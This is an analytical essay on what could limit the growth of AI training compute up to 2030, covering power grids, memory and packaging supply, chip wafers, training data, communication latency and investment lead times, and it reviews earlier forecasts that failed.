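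The grid is harder to expand. By 2024, new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Transformers took up to two years to arrive, recent power stations of more than 3 gigawatts took about five years to build, and a new transmission line takes about ten years. A plant that joined the queue in late 2026 and waited the average time would connect in late 2031, too late for a training run in 2030. A higher electricity price does little to shorten these times, because studies, permits and local opposition cause delays as well as construction.

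Generating power on site avoids the queue for a grid connection. EPRI reports that xAI ran gas generators at Colossus, in Memphis, while it waited for a 300-megawatt grid supply. The news reports EPRI links to mention Tesla batteries at the site and a lawsuit alleging that xAI operated more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines without permits. xAI got its power early, but it also got a legal dispute that a slower developer might have avoided. Gas also has to reach the site, and NextEra's chief executive named pipeline construction as a possible obstacle.

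A data center that can switch to batteries or its own generators for a few hours when the grid is busiest may need less new grid capacity, because the grid has to meet peak demand, which is well above the average. In 2023, US power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts from about 1,200 gigawatts of installed capacity, though much of the difference is unusable at any given moment because solar panels produce nothing at night and plants need maintenance. EPRI thinks that answering users' requests is easier to reschedule or move to another region than training, so this flexibility would help developers' other computing more than their largest training runs.

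Developers can also spread one training run across several sites. Google trained its Gemini models in data centers in more than one metropolitan area and has reportedly built clusters of linked data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites have to exchange model updates throughout training, which takes a lot of network capacity. Epoch AI calculated that a single 2024 network switch would need about five seconds to send one round of updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With many switches per link and the faster switches Epoch expected by 2030, the limit rises to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Extra fiber is cheap for a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

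Linking two sites a few miles apart can get around the limit on a single grid connection, but both sites may depend on the same overloaded utility. A developer has to link sites in different regions to escape a regional shortage.

### The predicted slowdown after GPT-5

A forecast posted on an online forum in 2024 shows how a prediction of a power limit can fail. Its author gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips used in the largest training runs would slow sharply right after GPT-5. GPT-4 had probably used 15,000 to 25,000 chips, drawing 15 to 25 megawatts. A model using ten times as many would need about 250 megawatts, more than the largest data center the author knew of, and the next tenfold step would need up to 2.5 gigawatts. If a site of that size took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only tenfold in that time, or 1.8-fold a year.

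The author later added a note that the claim was probably wrong, because developers seemed to have worked out how to train models across several data centers. Two replies had changed the author's mind. Nesov, who wrote one of them, published his own forecast of a slowdown the following year.

The original forecast listed training across several sites among its reasons for doubt but underrated that option. A worse mistake was using the largest existing data center to predict the size of the next one. Colossus reached 300 megawatts in 2025, and by then OpenAI was planning a 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene for 2026.

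The 1.8-fold annual growth that the author counted as slow would also have been slightly faster than the recent trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Growth of 1.8-fold looked like a sharp slowdown only because the author guessed that spending on the largest runs had been growing tenfold a year since ChatGPT came out. Like the forecasters who wrote about OpenAI's trend, the author could have been right that a very high rate would end without showing that growth would be low afterward.

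### Packaging and memory

TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers and then packages them with high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory feeds data to the processor quickly.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the global supply, the world would need about 100 million by 2030. Epoch expected chipmakers to produce enough, and its median projection was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single run.

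Chip output has so far grown fast enough to support a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that stock keeps tripling every year, it will pass 100 million in mid-2027, and if it only doubles each year, in spring 2028. Chip shortages are therefore unlikely to prevent the run by 2030. They matter more for how soon it happens and how fast compute grows afterward.

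The shortages are real, though. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on chip production that year. These estimates are uncertain because chip companies do not publish unit sales or most component details.

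Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. At the midpoints, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. These rates were near or above the top of the range that Epoch AI had projected in 2024 for chip production. Packaging supply was therefore quite elastic over two years, although it limited production in the meantime.

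Memory became the bottleneck in 2025. Demand rose because newer chips need more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. US export controls freed some supply by cutting off Chinese buyers, who had received an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone. Even so, the four designers used nearly all the world's supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage is likely to last through 2027.

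Memory is also the most expensive part of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. But components are only a small part of what a data center costs. Micron valued the whole market for high-bandwidth memory at $35 billion in 2025, about 9% of the $371 billion that, by a Bloomberg estimate, the largest data-center operators would invest in AI that year. The operators could have afforded a doubling of memory prices, which would have added roughly 9% to their costs.

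According to Epoch AI, some memory customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers. Such funding can start an expansion sooner, but a new factory still takes years.

### How long memory will be short

SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. In its third-quarter results, the company said this was because the most advanced processes are difficult and new factories take a long time to build (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026).

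In March 2026, Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding capacity would take at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) lists some of the projects under way. SK Hynix plans to finish a $13 billion packaging and testing plant at the end of 2027, a new Samsung factory should open by 2028, and Micron expects no output from its planned $9.6 billion Hiroshima plant before 2028.

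These companies benefit when customers expect a long shortage, since it encourages them to sign contracts at high prices. TechRadar similarly points to the companies' need to talk up future profits. But outside analysts also expect a shortage. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites their estimate that supply will cover about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027. It also reports that manufacturers need to raise output by 12% a year and will manage about 7.5%. Those figures presumably refer to memory of all kinds, because growth of 12% a year could not close a 40% gap in two years.

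Shifting manufacturing capacity from ordinary memory to memory for AI provides a one-time gain in supply and raises prices for other buyers. The research firm Gartner projected in February that memory and storage prices would rise 130% by the end of 2026, and that PC shipments would fall 10.4% and smartphone shipments 8.4% that year. The shift can continue only until manufacturers have converted all the capacity that suits AI or other customers outbid AI companies for what is left.

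SK Hynix could afford to build more. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that it made an operating profit of $62.1 billion in the third quarter and plans to spend at least $30 billion on capacity in the whole year, up from about $23 billion in 2025. It also plans to return $75 billion to shareholders, much of it from a one-time gain on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker. In July it raised $26.5 billion by listing shares in the United States, according to Finance.ua's *Глава SK Hynix прогнозирует глобальный дефицит чипов памяти* (2026).

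SK Hynix has reason to be careful, because a factory that opens in 2029 will have to earn its money back in the 2030s, when demand may be lower. By late October, the company's shares had fallen almost 50% from their mid-year peak because investors feared that construction delays and poor returns would slow spending on AI. Long-term contracts, which already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, reduce this risk by committing customers in advance.

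### Processor wafers and skilled staff

Advanced wafers have been a weaker limit because most go into phones, PCs and networking equipment, and AI companies can get more by outbidding the makers of those products. But Nvidia's next generation of chips will use a newer process, and Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

If AI chips use 12% of capacity, their use could grow by a factor of 8.3 before it filled today's capacity. Suppose total capacity grows 10% a year. AI would then take up all of it in a little over five years from 2025 if its use of wafers grows 65% a year, or in about three and a half years if its use doubles each year. Other customers would resist long before that, so the shortage should begin earlier. One reader who replied to *Slowdown After 2028* expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, but had no exact numbers.

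TSMC could build factories faster than it has. From 2014 to 2023, its capital spending grew 15% a year and its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Epoch AI calculated that if spending grew 50% a year, capacity might grow 27% a year, assuming the same ratio between the two. An advanced factory costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), which also describes an old rule of thumb that this cost doubles every four years. AI companies could easily finance several factories, but TSMC would have to staff them and run them for many years.

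The Irish Times' *Chipmakers facing a crisis due to shortages of engineers and technicians* (2024) suggested that a lack of workers might become the AI industry's biggest obstacle. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt considered a large expansion plausible, but found that manufacturing alone is unlikely to bring the world's cumulative compute above 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034 because of shortages of skilled people.

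This worldwide limit of 10³⁶ FLOP is too high to constrain AI compute in 2030. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, so the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform about 10³⁰ operations in a year at full speed. If that stock tripled every year until the end of 2034, it would perform about 2 × 10³⁴ operations in total, a fortieth of the limit. If it quadrupled every year, the total would be about a quarter of the limit. Staff shortages may delay particular factories, but the limit would allow the present trend to continue for years.

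### Growth after the one-time gains

One reader, replying to Nesov, split the growth of the largest run into three supply-side factors: the speed of each square millimeter of chip, the chip area the world produces for AI, and the share of that area used for the largest run. The reader's estimates for the next three years give growth of 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or about 3.3 times a year (the reader rounds to 3.4), close to Nesov's 3.55.

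| Factor | Yearly growth at first | Yearly growth later | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of chip area | 1.35 | 1.2 | Slower technical progress |
| Chip area produced for AI | 1.65 | 1.3 | AI runs out of spare factory capacity |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 1.5 | 1 | A share cannot pass 100% |
| All three | 3.3 | 1.56 | |

The increase in the share is entirely a one-time gain. If the share stopped rising while the other two factors kept growing, growth would fall to 1.35 × 1.65, or 2.2-fold a year. Growth in chip production is partly a one-time gain, because AI has been using wafers that would otherwise go to other products. Once no more wafers can be diverted, output can grow only as fast as companies build factories. The reader thought the later rate of 1.3-fold might be too optimistic.

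Nesov objected that a company's share of the chip market means little unless it is close to an extreme, because the company's spending determines how many chips it buys. The leading developers' shares are not yet close to an extreme. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide, depending on how long new chips take to install. The three companies therefore had 20% to 30% of the total, and OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%.

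OpenAI's share of the world's compute rose by about a third in 2025. At that pace, it would reach one third of the total between late 2028 and early 2030. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that the largest company would have that share. OpenAI could still increase its largest training run by using a larger fraction of its own chips. But once the leading developers' shares stop rising, their compute could keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry more than doubled its capital spending every year.

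Competition for existing chips has already intensified. The hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center and part of its second. The deal gives Anthropic hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents without adding any to the world's stock.

### Are these limits different from budgets?

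A company's board can vote in one meeting to raise a budget like the one Carey assumed, but a factory that opens in 2028 cannot supply memory in 2027. Customers have offered to finance SK Hynix's production lines, which is good evidence that the limit is not simply a low budget, because they are willing to spend more and still cannot get enough memory.

The new limits also rest on better measurements of chip production than Lohn and Musser had. By 2025, four chip designers were using more than 90% of two essential inputs, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. They can no longer get much more of either by outbidding its other users, so further growth depends on new or converted capacity.

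However, the capacity available in 2030 depends partly on how much suppliers choose to spend now. SK Hynix has the money to build more but is returning much of it to shareholders. It would probably expand faster if customers signed longer contracts or paid for factories themselves. A forecaster who treats suppliers' current plans as fixed may therefore repeat Carey's mistake, this time about suppliers' budgets. Such plans can become outdated quickly, as did the utilities' growth forecasts used in Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate.

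Memory supply is close to fixed for 2027 and much of 2028 because the factories that will produce it are already under construction. If new capacity takes four to five years, as Chey said, a decision made in late 2026 will add memory between late 2030 and late 2031. Converting existing lines or speeding up current projects may add supply sooner, but it is nearly too late for new factories to increase the supply for 2030. Power supply is more elastic, since developers can build gas plants, use several sites or move to regions with spare capacity, and electricity is a small enough part of their costs that they can pay much more for it.

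Even a firm limit on chip production would not necessarily stall growth in AI compute. Epoch AI's 2024 projection has chip output growing 1.3- to 2-fold a year and chip speed improving 1.44-fold a year, so the total computing speed of the chips made each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. That is slower than the fourfold annual growth in compute for recent training runs but much faster than the 1.4-fold growth Nesov expected after 2028. Growth would fall that low only if chipmakers stopped adding much capacity, which is unlikely while customers are offering to pay for their factories.

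## Training data and communication delays

A developer with enough money, power and chips still needs data to train on, and it has to get millions of chips to work on one model without leaving them idle most of the time. Spending more eases these two limits less directly than it eases limits on power and chips.

### Why larger runs need more text

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

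training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Researchers call the split that gives the best model compute-optimal. In the experiments behind Google's Chinchilla model, the compute-optimal split was about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, training compute in floating-point operations is about 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so the text needed grows with the square root of compute.

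By this rule, a training run of Grok 4's size (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) needs 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 needs 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens. That is 20 times as much text for 400 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the amount of text needed doubles every year.

In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the entire indexed web, at about 500 trillion tokens, would support a training run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If the largest run grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, it would reach that size in early 2029. The usable stock could be as small as 100 trillion tokens if developers have only existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as large as 3,000 trillion with private data. The compute a dataset can support grows with the square of its size, so this thirtyfold range in text becomes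 a 900-fold range in compute.

### The forecast of 2022 and its revision

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of text. The largest dataset then had about 2 trillion words, and datasets were growing by more than 50% a year. The stock of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news and filtered web pages, was about 9 trillion words (90% interval 4.6 to 17 trillion) and growing by 4–5% a year. They expected developers to use up the high-quality text around mid-2024, and almost certainly before 2027. Lower-quality text would last until about 2032 if datasets kept growing at the historical rate, or 2040 if limited compute slowed their growth.

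Two years later, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a revision under the same title. They now put the effective stock of public text at 300 trillion tokens, with an interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their central date was 2028, with a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. (At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would support about half that.)

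The forecast date for running out of training text moved about four years later for two reasons. The 2022 forecast was based on the assumption that about half of all high-quality data had to come from curated sources such as books and papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which made the estimated stock five times as large. Experiments also showed that developers could train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. If the need for text doubles every year, a stock 10 to 25 times as large lasts 3.3 to 4.6 years longer, which is consistent with the change in the forecast.

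The forecast for high-quality text failed. At 0.8 words per token, the top of the 2022 range is 21 trillion tokens. In 2025, the developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout disclosed datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens, though some of that text might not meet the 2022 definition of high quality. The broader forecast that text will run out has slipped to about 2028 and is unresolved.

The 2022 paper did list better filtering of low-quality text among the developments that could prove its forecast wrong. Its authors' forum post, *Will we run out of ML data?*, called it "unrealistic" to assume that trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency. Readers who took 2024 or 2026 as a firm date ignored these caveats.

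Filtering data better and repeating it in training are largely one-time gains, and the 2024 estimate already includes both. Private text is the main remaining reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text from social media and messaging apps could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using this text would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies hold the data.

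Developers may also run out of text sooner. Many train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal because the result is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward to 2027. Meta had already overtrained one Llama 3 model by a factor of ten.

Even when the text runs out, developers can keep adding parameters. Using a simple model with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that the resulting gains could match those from up to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training before leveling off. Training compute could therefore keep growing for several years after the text ran out, though each further increase would bring a smaller improvement.

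### Sparse models need more text

Nesov argued in *Slowdown After 2028* that text will become scarce sooner than the Chinchilla rule suggests. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, get better results from the same compute but need more text. A paper from January 2025 found that a model with one in eight parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many.

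Meta measured an optimum of 40 tokens per parameter for its Llama 3 405B model, twice the Chinchilla figure. Nesov's figure of 240 tokens per active parameter is six times Meta's. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which he expected in 2026, would need 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion tokens. All of Common Crawl, unfiltered, had about 240 trillion tokens.

For a fixed amount of text, the largest compute-optimal training run uses 6 × tokens² ÷ (tokens per parameter) FLOP. Raising the number of tokens per parameter from 20 to 240 makes that run twelve times smaller.

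| Text processed in training | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter (FLOP) | At 240 tokens per active parameter (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion tokens (40 trillion, five times over) | 1 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 300 trillion (effective stock, 2024 estimate) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 500 trillion (indexed web, once) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2,500 trillion (indexed web, five times over) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁹ |

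The last row is too optimistic, because much of the web is not worth training on. Filtering for FineWeb, a web dataset, removed about 85% of the tokens. If developers kept 15% of the indexed web and trained on it five times, they would have 375 trillion tokens, close to the 2024 estimate. At Nesov's ratio, that estimate supports a run only four times the size of Grok 4. Developers would have reached that size in mid-2026 if compute had kept growing fourfold a year.

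The ratio of 240 is less certain than the 2024 estimate of the stock. It combines results from two experiments and extrapolates them to much larger models, and Nesov said only that it "might well turn out to be optimal". Developers can also choose a less sparse model. With one in eight parameters active, the run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 280 trillion tokens, or 46 trillion repeated six times. Reaching the same quality would take more compute than with a sparser model, so a shortage of text would then increase the demand for compute.

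A 2023 paper found that repeating training text up to about five times works nearly as well as having five times as much new text, and that up to 15 repetitions are still somewhat useful. At Nesov's ratio, a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens. This could be 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, but he thought that much repetition would probably not work very well.

One reader pointed out that the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A dataset of 40 trillion tokens may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it might help less. Another reader replied that some things appear only rarely even in a very large dataset, and a model keeps learning from further mentions of them. An experiment with larger datasets could settle this. The answer matters because using the same text five times allows a compute-optimal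 run 25 times as large.

### Images, video and synthetic data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video and perhaps 10 trillion images. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens, they add about 440 trillion tokens and nearly double the stock of training data. Under the square rule, by which compute grows with the square of the data, this would allow a training run 3.5 times as large. Epoch AI instead says the run could be ten times as large, which would require tripling the data. Audio would add only another 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

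The figure of 22 tokens assumes very efficient encoding, and it measures the amount of data, not what a model can learn from it. Video may teach a model to recognize objects without improving its reasoning or writing much, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of transfer has been little studied. Counting all media, Epoch AI estimates that data would allow a largest run of between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³² FLOP in 2030, the widest range for any of its four limits. Sevilla told Semafor that broader kinds of data might be enough to continue the pace of scaling, which had made him and his colleagues "a bit more optimistic".

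Models can also generate text for other models to learn from. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a program can test whether code runs correctly, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the good ones. Epoch AI estimated how much compute this would take from earlier work on having a model reason step by step. That improved the model's answers as much as ten times more training compute would have, but producing each answer took ten times as much compute. Generating a dataset this way for a model ten times as large would take about as much compute as training the model, so the total would double. If compute grows fourfold a year, that doubling amounts to a six-month delay.

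That estimate is speculative, because no one had shown that the method works for training a frontier model from scratch. If the checks are imperfect, using more compute to generate text may stop improving its quality. Models that learn mostly from other models' output can also get worse, as researchers found with a language model that Meta released in 2022.

Epoch AI says that DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train the model on them. That difference may explain much of the gap between OpenAI's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's much lower one. If developers of language models also use far more compute to generate data than to train on it, the size of the largest run will depend on whether analysts count the compute used to generate the data.

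### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning uses checkable problems, such as mathematics and programming tasks, more directly. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Developers need such problems but little new human text. If models keep improving as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, a shortage of text will not limit useful training compute.

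Nesov doubted in 2025 that this would happen. At the time, no public evidence showed that the method kept working beyond a modest amount of training, or that the gains extended far beyond competition mathematics and coding. He suspected that the method mostly brought out abilities the model already had. In one experiment, researchers trained ordinary models on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning and got results comparable to reinforcement learning. If 1,000 examples are enough, the model must have learned most of the skill beforehand.

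He also cited a 2025 paper in which models tried each problem many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Increasing training from 150 steps to 450 did not raise this crossover point and sometimes lowered it. Nesov took this as a sign that the original model might limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

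This is reasonable evidence about short training runs, but it can't show what happens with a thousand times more compute. Nesov pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, did gain new abilities from reinforcement learning, and he expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. The comparison also understates the method's commercial value. A customer usually can't tell which of 400 answers is correct, so a model that gets the answer right on the first attempt is worth much more, even if the original model would have found it eventually.

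If Nesov's suspicion is right, a shortage of text would also limit reinforcement learning indirectly. Developers could still use more compute for it, but the gains would depend on a base model whose training had run short of text. If he is wrong, the shortage would mainly limit the first stage of training. *Report on frontier model training* argues that data probably won't become a major bottleneck, though the available substitutes may not support growth as fast as in the past.

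### Why a training run takes a minimum time

Training changes a model's parameters in steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change the parameters to reduce the error, and update them. The next step uses the new parameters, so it cannot start until the update is finished. Within a step, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order and then in reverse. In a very large run, many chips share the work of each layer and have to exchange results before the next layer can start.

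Each of these operations has a latency, a minimum delay that remains however many chips the developer adds. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* assumes 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, the main operation in a layer. With 120 layers and two multiplications per layer in each direction:

minimum time per step = 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

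Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process about 7 quadrillion tokens in that time. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has almost 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall. Present training runs are far below it. A compute-optimal run of Grok 4's size would take 10 million steps at this batch size, so each step could last 0.8 seconds, about 180 times the minimum, and the run would still finish in three months.

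The broader 2024 analysis put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 1 × 10³² FLOP. It assumed longer delays, because messages take longer when more servers coordinate, but it also allowed nine months for training and started from batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored size for GPT-4. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run would reach the bottom of this range in late 2031.

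Latency limits how many tokens a model can process, so a model trained at Nesov's ratio, which requires twelve times as many tokens per parameter, would reach the latency wall with about a twelfth of the compute. The bottom of Epoch AI's range would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only slightly above the run it considers feasible by 2030. That figure assumes both the most pessimistic delays and a very sparse model, and *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) notes that sparse models may be able to use larger batches.

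### When chips start waiting for data

Chips become less efficient long before a run reaches the latency wall. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but requires reading or writing only 3d² numbers. Halving d to spread the work over more chips cuts the arithmetic in each piece by a factor of eight but the data movement by only a factor of four. When d is below about 900, an H100 spends more time moving data than calculating. Communication between chips causes a similar problem.

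Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects together and found that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run on hardware of the time. The paper rounds this to 10²⁸. If training compute grew fourfold each year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach that point in early 2028.

A developer can exceed this limit by paying for more chips. Under the paper's approximations, ten times as many chips would then deliver only about five times as much computing speed, and a tenfold increase in speed would take 20 to 30 times as many chips. At the latency wall, adding chips no longer increases speed.

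Longer training also raises the threshold, which grows with the square of training time in the paper's formula. A nine-month run could therefore be nine times as large as a three-month run before efficiency falls, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size of Epoch AI's 2030 run.

### Larger batches and newer hardware

The threshold also rises with the square of the batch size. With larger batches, training takes fewer steps and chips can do more of the work at the same time. But the returns diminish beyond what *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) calls the critical batch size. Each batch is used to estimate how to change the parameters, and once that estimate is accurate enough, adding more text helps little. In one standard approximation, a step at the critical batch size makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch, and a step at four times the critical batch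 size makes 80% as much.

The critical batch size grows during training and is larger for better models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), which came out days before their paper, found that it depends mainly on the amount of training text and grows roughly with the square root of that amount. Epoch AI calculated that with this faster growth, efficiency would not start to fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a hundred times the original threshold and 15 times the size of the 2030 run.

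By that formula, a run on 820 trillion tokens could use batches of about 180 million tokens, 45 times the 4 million that Epoch AI used to illustrate the wall. This is a very long extrapolation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the same law to choose its batch sizes, with a 20% safety margin, but its largest training run had only 152 billion tokens.

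The H100 calculates much faster than its predecessor, the A100, but its connections and memory did not improve as much, so its limit on efficient training is lower. Better networks help more than newer chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that specialized high-speed connections already on sale would raise that limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Nvidia's Blackwell racks also reduce traffic over slower links because they closely connect 72 chips, compared with eight in the servers that the older estimates used.

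Reducing latency is harder. According to Epoch AI, it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Cutting latency tenfold would raise the latency wall a hundredfold, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubted that better connections could reduce it by more than that with anything like current technology. Models with fewer layers would also help, but researchers know little about how much this would reduce performance.

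### The same worry in 2022

Developers got around the difficulty of linking many chips, CSET's main worry in 2022, by dividing the work in several ways at once. The developers of Falcon-180B, a 2023 language model, split each batch into 64 parts, the model's layers into eight groups, and the work within each layer among eight chips, for a total of 4,096 chips. *Report on frontier model training* explains that each of these methods runs into a bottleneck at large scale when used alone.

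The 2022 brief relied largely on experts' doubts, whereas the newer analysis accounts for all these methods together, gives a training run size at which efficiency should fall, and identifies the assumptions that matter most. A forecaster who treats 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as a ceiling would still repeat the 2022 mistake of assuming that training methods stay fixed, since longer runs, larger batches and better networks can each raise the threshold by a factor of nine or more. The latency wall is much harder to move, but on most assumptions growth would not reach it before 2030.

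## Construction times and the pace measured in 2025–2026

A developer may have the money, power, chips and data for a larger system and still have to wait while other companies build it. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this wait would slow compute growth even if no input ran out.

### Investing in steps

Edelman and Ho start from uncertainty about returns. A system a thousand times larger would cost at least a thousand times as much, and the second phase of xAI's Colossus had already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to fund a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and to see what the resulting products earn before funding the next one.

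How long investors wait depends on the lead time, which Edelman and Ho count from when a project is planned to when the model is released. Larger systems have longer lead times because they need things that do not exist yet.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
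| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by 4 to 5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases. Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase adds about a year.

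The shortest lead times are based on direct evidence. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of chips within days, and Meta took six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to one of its clusters. The estimate for a new chip factory involves more judgment. TSMC's factory in Arizona is expected to take about three years to build, and Edelman and Ho add one or two more for permits and other preparation.

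### From 2030 to 2035

They estimated that OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion in late 2030, after ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2, or 5.3 years. That growth amounts to 1.8 tenfold increases. If each one delayed the date by a year, it would move to the second half of 2032.

Edelman and Ho get a later date, about 2035, because they let the delays accumulate. They describe this adjustment in words and give no formula, but a simple rule reproduces their result. Growth that used to take one year now takes one year plus all the lead time added so far:

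yearly growth = 2.2^(1 ÷ (1 + added lead time in years))

| Value of OpenAI's compute | Date at 2.2-fold a year | Date with longer lead times | Yearly growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | mid-2025 | mid-2025 | 2.2 |
| $50 billion | start of 2027 | mid-2027 | 1.7 |
| $150 billion | mid-2028 | late 2029 | 1.5 |
| $500 billion | end of 2029 | early 2033 | 1.4 |
| $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2035 | 1.3 |

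Growth in this table never comes close to stopping. In late 2029, the value of OpenAI's compute is still growing by about half each year. If a dollar also buys 1.35 times as much computing speed each year as the year before, OpenAI's total speed roughly doubles annually, which is much slower than fourfold growth.

### Delay without a ceiling

Edelman and Ho's argument does not need a ceiling of any kind, whereas Carey and Nesov each had to estimate how much developers could spend. Suppose a developer triples its compute at every step and waits for revenue before starting the next one. Compute grows 3x a year if each step takes one year, 1.7x if it takes two, and 1.3x if it takes four. Growth slows as steps take longer, even though the developer can afford every factory and power plant and builders eventually finish all of them.

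So a critic of the argument has to show that lead times are shorter than claimed or that developers don't wait, not just that developers have more money than expected.

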